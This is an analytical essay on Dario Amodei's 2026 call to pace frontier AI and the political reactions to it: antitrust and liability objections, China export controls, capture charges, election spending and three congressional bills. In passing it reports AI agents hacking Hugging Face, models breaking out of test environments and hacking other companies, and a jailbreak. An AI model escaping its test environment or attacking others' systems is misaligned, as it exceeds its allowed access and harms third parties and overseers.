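Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, an introduction to the French translation, Puel (2026) contrasted the essay with Amodei's position in January, when he thought authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down. Puel said this was the first time a lab had committed to its own measures without waiting for the others, but considered the measures modest.

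Letting evaluators in does not oblige Anthropic to train or release anything more slowly. Amodei still wasn't offering to slow down alone, so his main objection from January remained.

The new position also fits his July 2025 podcast interview, in which he said he would call for a slowdown if the methods for controlling models fell behind. Critics can question whether that had happened 14 months later, but he had stated the condition before he made the call.

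### Support from rivals, and a "hoax"

Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. He had suggested in July that developers might need to slow down so that society could catch up. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters.

The next day, at his golf course in Ireland, Trump answered a reporter's question about a slowdown. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that the government could put some guardrails in place. By using the word "hoax", he accused people like Amodei of lying as well as of being wrong. Coxon's resignation is evidence against the accusation of lying. Nobody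 has seen a swarm of agents take over the internet, but the smaller attack behind Amodei's forecast was real, and OpenAI had disclosed it itself.

In September, two days before the essay came out, Jensen Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the kind of catastrophe others were warning about and suggested that they had "ulterior reasons" for the warnings. Nobody can know that the chance is zero, and Amodei can't know that it is large. But if the harm were very great, even a one percent chance would be enough to justify some precautions.

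Huang's interests were mixed. Companies that slow down may buy fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia. But Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic and would gain if its value rose.

### Sacks's case against a pacing agreement

Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, made a more careful argument than Trump or Huang. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply, which was roughly that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so nobody is stopping them from slowing down if they think it is moving too fast. He argued that they don't need the government to suspend antitrust law so they can "form a cartel". He also saw no need for an approval process, because customers and product liability already punish companies that sell dangerous products.

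This accusation differed from the one Sacks made in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was frightening people to get laws that hurt start-ups. He was now willing to let the labs act on their fears but objected to what they wanted in return. He had also extended the charge to OpenAI.

#### Could the labs slow down unasked?

Any one company can legally train its next model more slowly. Amodei's difficulty is that the others might not slow down, and one of them would then take the lead, as Favaro and Clark argued in June.

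That reply was stronger in June than in September. By September the heads of the other leading American labs had said publicly that they wanted to slow down too. If they all meant it, each could have eased off and watched what the others did. But agreeing with an essay did not commit a lab to slowing down, and a lab could still carry on in secret. The first step of Amodei's plan, placing evaluators inside each lab, would make cheating easier to detect, and so could make the voluntary slowdown that Sacks recommended more workable.

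Sacks was defending antitrust law, but he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". Antitrust law restricts that kind of agreement between competitors.

#### Would a waiver create a cartel?

Sacks was right that an agreement among the leading labs on how fast their models could improve looks like a cartel. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even when they think they have good reasons. Under such an agreement, customers would wait longer for better models and the labs could spend less on competing.

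The companies had this legal worry before September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper from November 2025, described real concern inside the labs that working together on safety could bring antitrust investigations. It quoted an earlier request by Anthropic for regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. It also cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Keeping that promise might itself raise antitrust questions.

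Guidance is a much smaller favor than a waiver, because it tells companies what the law already allows, while a waiver lets them do what the law forbids. Customers lose little when labs share a way of testing whether a model will help build a pathogen, but they lose quite a lot when labs agree on when to release their next models. Amodei's second step included both common standards and limits on speed, and the cartel charge applies mainly to the limits.

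Some writers who disliked the administration also sided with Sacks against the exemption. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But they proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington had what they considered real leadership. They thought the labs should be able to discuss safety without an exemption, while Sacks thought each company should proceed on its own.

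#### Is product liability discipline enough?

Product liability makes a company pay when its product injures someone. Its advantages over an approval regime are that no official has to predict which model will be dangerous, and a start-up pays nothing unless it does harm. Anthropic saw these advantages in 2024, when it asked California in its letter on SB 1047 to rely on liability after a catastrophe instead of enforcement before one. Sacks was now defending a position fairly close to Anthropic's old one.

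Liability works badly for the harms Amodei fears most. Suppose a model causes $5 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion. Even if the victims win every case, the company can pay at most a fifth of what it owes, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. In the worst case, nobody would be left to sue. Lawsuits also do little about near misses. The attack on Hugging Face caused only minor economic damage, so a court would have little to award, even if Amodei is right that the same behavior in a stronger model could be catastrophic.

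Constantin pointed out that Europe was about to try strict liability for software. From December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable without having been careless. But the EU also regulates the most capable models directly through its AI Act, so it does not rely on liability alone.

In November, Amodei answered Sacks's complaint that the labs wanted an approval process to supersede product liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies need regulation in addition to liability, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic had said the same about lawsuits in its June proposal, so the complaint was wrong about Anthropic.

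Critics could still fault Amodei for proposing a more lenient standard than Europe's strict liability. He wrote that companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, so a careful developer would owe nothing for the damage its model did.

#### Doubts about the evaluators

Sacks also questioned whether METR was independent of Anthropic. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, objected instead to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, whereas METR can't penalize anyone.

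The comparison does fail there, at least for Anthropic's voluntary version. But an evaluator can still report what it finds, and a company about to go public has reason to fear a bad report. Amodei also asked governments to require the same access at every frontier company, a requirement that could carry penalties. He could not satisfy both Sacks, who objected to giving the government more power over the labs, and Karpf, who objected to giving it too little.

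### A gift to China or a Cold War script

Trump's worry about China was the most common objection to the essay in the United States. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, supported the president's view that whoever wins the AI race wins. On this view, an American slowdown would give the lead to China, whose government has not agreed to slow down.

Amodei's answer was to slow China down as well. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centers outside China. He also wanted action against the distillation of American models. He thought these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

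A made-up example shows why he needed both halves. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese lab and both are improving at the same speed. If only the American lab halves its speed, the Chinese lab catches up after a year. If export controls halve the Chinese lab's speed too, it never catches up, and it needs a year instead of six months to reach the American lab's current level.

Leavy's objection therefore holds against a slowdown without effective export controls. With those controls, the slowdown looks much worse to Beijing. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These are interested parties, but they had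 noticed a real tension. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that Amodei admits a global slowdown requires China's cooperation while openly trying to increase the American lead over China.

Salib (2026) took up the same problem from the American side in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposed that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring about a deal that binds both countries. Restrictions help in bargaining only if China can end them by cooperating. Amodei wrote in November that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place regardless of what China does, China gains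 much less by agreeing.

The administration took one small step in that direction around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei later applauded the hotline. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety more broadly, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

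### Would Anthropic profit from a slowdown?

Huang's charge of "ulterior reasons" was easy to make because Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf noted that Amodei's serious worries had not been enough to make him delay the share sale.

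Other critics argued that Anthropic stood to gain from fear of AI. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who said he had once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that a company whose product will supposedly decide the future of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure". He said this makes the company more important to governments, raises barriers to entry and increases its value. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models, which were challenging it on cost and performance. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the podcast *All-In* with Sacks, wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic.

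Palihapitiya's version is the weakest, since Amodei's plan would include Anthropic's three largest American competitors in any agreement. The business case is stronger when applied to the leading companies as a group. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant to reassure people who feared that caution would sacrifice too much, but a skeptic can also take it to mean that the leading companies would keep their lead.

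How much a slowdown would cost Anthropic depends on whether the other labs slow down too. If investors valued the company at $1 trillion and discounted future profits at 10 percent a year, delaying all of those profits by a year would cut its value by about 9 percent, or $90 billion. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would probably also lose a good part of its market, so a company acting only out of self-interest would not volunteer to do it.

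A joint slowdown could cost a company nothing. A company that expects to capture 30 percent of the industry's profits would break even on a year's delay if the agreement raised its expected share to 33 percent. It would also save money by postponing some spending on the next generation of models. The potential losses are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere about a joint slowdown, though they would be strong evidence if it ever slowed down alone.

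The design of the limit matters even more. If a rule halves every company's rate of improvement, the leader keeps its lead for twice as long, like the American lab in the example about China. But if a rule applies only to companies at the frontier, those further behind could keep going at full speed until they caught up, which would help Anthropic's weaker competitors at Anthropic's expense. Amodei's phrase "the rate of unchecked AI progress" could describe a limit of either kind. Which kind a bill adopts would help show whether pacing is regulatory capture.

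### What agreement among rivals shows

Support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI makes one form of the capture charge much less likely. In Salop and Scheffman's theory, one dominant firm raises its competitors' costs. If Amodei's plan were meant to hurt OpenAI, Altman had every reason to say so, and Musk, who had sided with Anthropic's accusers a year earlier, would gladly have joined him. But neither man made that accusation.

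Their support does fit Andreessen's older charge of a government-protected cartel. Stigler would have expected the established companies all to support a barrier against newcomers, because they would all benefit. Suppliers, customers and smaller competitors would be the ones likely to object, and the chief executive of Nvidia, a supplier, did object.

The companies' agreement is weaker evidence of real danger because they also share a financial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list on the stock market, where each could be worth many hundreds of billions of dollars, and both gain if investors believe their technology is powerful. Coxon, who was giving up his job, and the Mistral and Hugging Face employees who signed the July statement are better witnesses on whether the danger is real than any of the chief executives.

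Microsoft's support also carries some weight, because Nadella was trying to spread a more hopeful message about AI at the same time. He was hardly an outsider, though, since Microsoft is a major investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The memo about effective altruism

In the week of September 21, a memo about effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a Trump political adviser who worked outside the White House. The adviser called the movement fringe and cultish, and wrote that it had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also wrote that effective altruists put foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families", and future people and possible machine minds before living Americans. The shrimp line refers to the movement's interest in animal suffering.

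The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who had built the movement's network. The memo also named his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, and called these connections "the Anthropic knot". It mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not directly connect Amodei to any of those three subjects.

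Anthropic's first two investment rounds show that some of the connections to the movement are real, but calling Amodei one of its founders is a much larger claim. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Axios described as closely affiliated with the movement's ideas, had been arguing for better use of charitable money long before Anthropic existed.

Even an accurate history of the movement would not settle any of the three charges, because a person can learn about a danger from people with odd views on other subjects, such as shrimp, and still be right about it. If anything, the memo weakens the accusation that the fear is a sales pitch. Sacks had described a company that spread fear to get favorable rules, while the adviser's memo presents Amodei as a sincere ideologue. A cynical monopolist would not need the ideology, though both descriptions could be partly true.

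Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei told interviewers that he was not a member, and continued to talk about AI's benefits. These statements are about what people at the company call themselves and don't deny the early funding or the family connection, so a hostile reader could call them evasive. A plainer reply would have admitted the history and explained why it has no bearing on whether a model can help build a weapon.

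Axios reported that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, but people around Trump still saw Amodei as its main spokesman, partly because of his earlier disputes with the administration. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials had advised against it. One of them told Axios that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

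### At the White House

On September 29, five days after Axios published its story about the memo, Trump met technology executives at the White House, including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amodei and Huang, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Huang, who had been criticizing Amodei in interviews for more than a year, pressed him in person.

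Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the leaders of six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

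The accord was closer to Sacks's position than to Amodei's, because companies promised to behave well and the government required nothing. A voluntary promise doesn't keep start-ups out of the market, so it is hard to call this regulatory capture in Stigler's sense. Critics who worry that the industry gets rules that are too weak have a stronger case, since SB 53 at least lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own safety policy.

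The same day, Trump also signed an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies were to use the new term and the abbreviation "SI" in official communications.

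Two weeks earlier Trump had said that people were worrying about things that would not happen. Now he was using "superintelligence", the name of what Coxon feared, to compliment American industry. This does not mean that he had come to accept the danger. The new name makes the danger harder to discuss, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass humans, while the order applies it to AI in general. A proposal to delay superintelligence could now sound like a proposal to delay all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

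### From an appeal to a speed limit

In November, Amodei turned his appeal into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps toward following the other principles voluntarily.

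A speed limit set by Congress would answer part of Sacks's objection, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring and would not need an antitrust waiver. But it would also revive the charge of regulatory capture, since the leading companies would be asking the government for a rule they could probably accept. Amodei did give up one thing an incumbent would normally want when he wrote that a federal law should mainly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

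He began this essay with the benefits of AI too, along with his own move into the field from biology. He compared AI to the human mind, which is capable of great good and great harm. He thought it was a mistake to weigh the benefits against the risk as if the risk were fixed, because developers could make it very small. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

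Amodei also gave a more candid account of the race to the top. He said that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admitted that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In 2025 he had talked mainly about the influence on other companies' practices.

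Mowshowitz, who published his response on December 2, was unconvinced by Amodei's optimism. He wrote that the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts, without really arguing for it, that everything can turn out well. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was racing toward superintelligence so that it could also race to the top, and that even its best practices were woefully inadequate. He agreed with Amodei about liability and state laws. Amodei had claimed that the company often gave up revenue for its mission, and Mowshowitz replied that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

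By then, the passages about benefits had annoyed safety advocates without visibly reassuring Trump's allies, whose memo appeared less than two weeks after an essay that began with curing diseases. The passages may still have been sincere, since Amodei has described much the same benefits since 2024, even as what he wanted from the government changed several times.

Enforcing a slowdown requires a way to measure AI progress. Anthropic addressed this on December 4, in chief science officer Jared Kaplan's post on measuring capabilities. The obvious method, a limit on the computing power used in training, would affect companies unequally. As Anthropic's own 2026 models had shown, a company with better methods could obey such a limit and keep improving, while a less efficient competitor had to stop. The limit's advantage is that a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge intelligence.

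A limit of that kind might have suited Anthropic very well. The company made that advantage harder to obtain by publishing figures that show the measure's weakness. Kaplan's alternative, testing how well a model predicts text, would also catch efficient companies, but a lab could stay under the limit in the first stage of training and make up the difference later with reinforcement learning.

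## Evidence on whether the positioning worked politically

By December 2026 Dario Amodei had spent more than two years talking about AI's benefits and dangers together. This approach could succeed with some audiences and fail with others. He needed officials to treat Anthropic fairly, legislators to pass the laws he proposed, voters to take the danger seriously without dismissing him as a doomer, and customers and investors to keep paying.

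| Audience | Evidence of success | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The administration | Officials adopt policies Anthropic asked for and stop singling it out | Orders and bans aimed at the company |
| Legislators | Bills contain its specific requests, and sponsors cite its arguments | Bills ignore its requests, or sponsors describe the labs as the problem |
| Voters | People who hear the message support regulation or trust the speaker more than people who don't | No difference, or less trust |
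| Customers and investors | Sales and share price are higher than they would have been if the company had kept quiet | They are lower |

In an essay on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown, and by early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. This timing doesn't prove that the essay led to the bills. The public had learned over the summer that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Democrats won an election in November, so Congress might have acted without the essay.

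A randomized experiment could test whether the positioning influenced voters. For officials and legislators, the best available evidence is usually their own account of why they acted. Comparing Anthropic with a quieter company, most obviously OpenAI, might also help, but the two companies differed in their political donations too.

### The administration

The positioning failed if judged by how officials treated Anthropic. Trump responded directly to the September essay by calling the danger a hoax, and his allies followed with the memo about effective altruism. One of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk still stood.

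Federal policy moved toward more oversight of AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Anthropic had asked Congress in June to require outside evaluation. The paper also says that a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does.

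The administration adopted something close to part of Anthropic's program but remained hostile to the company. Mythos's hacking ability and the Fable 5 jailbreak probably had more to do with this than any essay did.

### What voters already believed

Many Americans were worried about AI before most of the public could have heard of Amodei. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was 50 percent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, and Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers.

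The jump came as ChatGPT spread and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk, so the poll can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. The number then stayed flat for two years, while Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted mass job losses and Congress debated the moratorium. If Anthropic's message changed how worried people were, the change didn't show up in Pew's results.

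Support for rules was also high early on. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The wording probably increased support, because it mentioned slower development but not the risk of falling behind China, which Trump and many others emphasize.

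About six in ten adults told Pew in August 2024 that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Neither Pew nor Gallup asked about Anthropic or Amodei by name in these surveys, so the results can't show whether the public trusts Anthropic more than other companies.

By late 2026 AI had become an election issue. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Because the question combined AI with data centers, the 56 percent may include people who oppose data centers over electricity bills but have no opinion about runaway AI. Hashim and colleagues report a poll, commissioned by their own publication, in which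 voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

These majorities are good news for people who want regulation, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic chose an effective message, because a politician could have found most of them in 2025 without reading anything by Amodei.

### Experiments on warnings and self-interest

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closest to testing the two halves of the message. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which still worried them much more.

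That counters a common complaint about the labs, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It doesn't answer the question about Amodei's essays. Each group saw one kind of headline, so nobody read a warning and a promise together. The headlines also did not come from a chief executive with a product to sell.

A 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams bears on the second point. People read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that courts should have more power or less. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for less, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more, which was against his own interest.

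An AI executive who asks for regulation resembles the criminal who asks for stronger courts. He appears to be arguing against his own interest, which should make him unusually believable. If Sacks or Huang can convince people that regulation would help Anthropic, Amodei's request will look like a sales tactic and he will lose that credibility. The charge of regulatory capture can therefore do damage even when it is wrong about the bill in question. This argument extrapolates from a study of crime to a dispute about software, so how much damage the charge has done is unknown.

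Nobody seems to have published a randomized study of the paired message itself, though one would be easy to design. Participants would read a warning, a promise of benefits, both or neither, and half of each group would learn that the speaker runs an AI company. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, when opinion is evenly divided, takes about 1,600 people per group, or roughly 12,500 for all eight. A survey that large would still cost little compared with what both sides spent on the midterms.

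### The money

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among its other large donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

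In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. The gift was about 0.3 percent of the annual sales Amodei had reported the previous October. Like Leading the Future, the Public First network has one arm for each party.

This was a bigger commitment than suggesting a tax in an interview. It was also the ordinary way for a company to seek influence over its regulators, and it gave critics something more concrete than a speech to cite. Andreessen, who had accused others of wanting a government-protected cartel, was paying to influence the same rules. He could answer that he wanted fewer rules, though a national rulebook that overrides state laws is also a government favor to the companies it covers.

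AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, by the count Stan cites. That was about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups of all kinds spent on the midterms, a total reported in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. But the AI money was concentrated. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it to support or oppose one man, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

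Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who cowrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In June he finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but Lasher also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

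Leading the Future also prompted other donors to give. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, a total that may overlap with Public First's. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism, told her he started giving after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He didn't want politicians to feel they couldn't talk about AI because a rich and ruthless group would go after them. By his account, donors gave money for regulation in response to the industry's threats that they had not given in response to Anthropic's warnings.

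Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. A watchdog group alleged that the network had broken disclosure rules by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions about its spending.

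### What the midterms can and can't show

On November 3 Democrats took both the House and the Senate and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. In South Carolina, Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

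This race is weak evidence of how voters judged the industry, because Republicans were losing nearly everywhere that year. Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. Republicans backed by Public First also did badly. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. A national swing of that size would have produced much the same results without either network.

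Win rates are even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined the record of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favor rules on AI and data centers, won all six of its races. If each of those candidates had started with an 85 percent chance, all six would have won about 38 percent of the time without the committee's help.

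Shaunna Thomas, who runs the pro-regulation group Guardrails Alliance, proposed a better test before the election. She told Axios to watch whether candidates who took AI industry money and opposed real regulation lost, and whether people clearly understood the money as a central reason. Graham's defeat is one example of the first. The second is much harder to show. Shakeel Hashim, a writer who favors strong AI laws, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

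The local results were clearer. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. These results are of limited help to Anthropic, which needs data centers. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. A voter who dislikes AI may support both a safety law that Anthropic wants and a construction ban that it doesn't.

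The election may matter more for what members of Congress believe about it. White argues that crypto's political money works mainly because lawmakers fear it. Hashim expects them to be less afraid of the AI industry's political committees after South Carolina, and predicts that Congress will pass a strong bill in early 2027. He may be right, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

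### Three bills in Congress

The best direct evidence that the warnings reached a legislator comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that experts and industry executives were clearly warning of serious threats and that Congress had to heed them. He called independent monitors inside AI companies, the first step of Amodei's plan, one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

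Schiff, a sitting senator, repeated a specific request from the industry within a day or so. He welcomed the biggest companies "clamoring for regulation" and took the request as help, although Sacks had seen a plot. Schiff didn't say that Amodei had persuaded him. He wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from companies, workers and researchers, and he also mentioned rogue AI agents.

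When Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, two other proposals were already circulating. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte's name is not on the revision so far. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

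All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with what Anthropic asked for in its June outline and in Amodei's November essay.

| | Anthropic, June and November | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Outside evaluators, some working inside the company | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
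| Approval before release | Not required | Not required | Required | Models must meet government standards, and Commerce can block a release |
| Limits on the pace of progress | A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can set bounds on growth in capabilities |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Trahan's revised bill is closest to the June outline, but only the SAFE AI Act includes something like the speed limit Amodei asked for in November. Hashim and colleagues think the Act's human oversight rules would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

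However, the FRONTIER Act's resemblance to Anthropic's proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. That draft came out in early June, about the same time as Anthropic's proposal, so its drafters can hardly have copied the published outline. Anthropic could have made the same suggestions to them in private. Just as possibly, Anthropic borrowed from Congress, or both took the ideas from researchers who had discussed outside audits for years.

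Obernolte's reasons for the July bill also differed from Amodei's. He said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, but also avoid undermining innovation and keep the United States in the lead. A summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) also listed the goal of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, which was Sacks's main complaint in 2025.

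The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act accepted the labs' fears but did not trust the labs. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Beyer cited the recent incidents and the growing number of expert warnings. Their argument did not visibly rely on promised cures for disease. Anthropic's warnings may have helped produce this bill, which would put government inspectors in the company's offices and make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to.

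A firm that had captured its regulators would be unlikely to end up with a bill like that. But all three are still only proposals, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will have to start again. The strictest parts could also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, or in late 2028 if Trump signed it next spring, and Jack Clark has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

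In early December, members of both parties harshly questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it. The hearings may help Amodei's case for chip controls more than anything he has written on the subject, but any benefit would come from a smuggling investigation rather than his messaging.

### The draft Anthropic circulated

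Anthropic's draft bill fits the critics' account better than the company's essays do. On October 16 Politico published a discussion draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Several of its provisions would have been more lenient toward developers than the June outline suggested.

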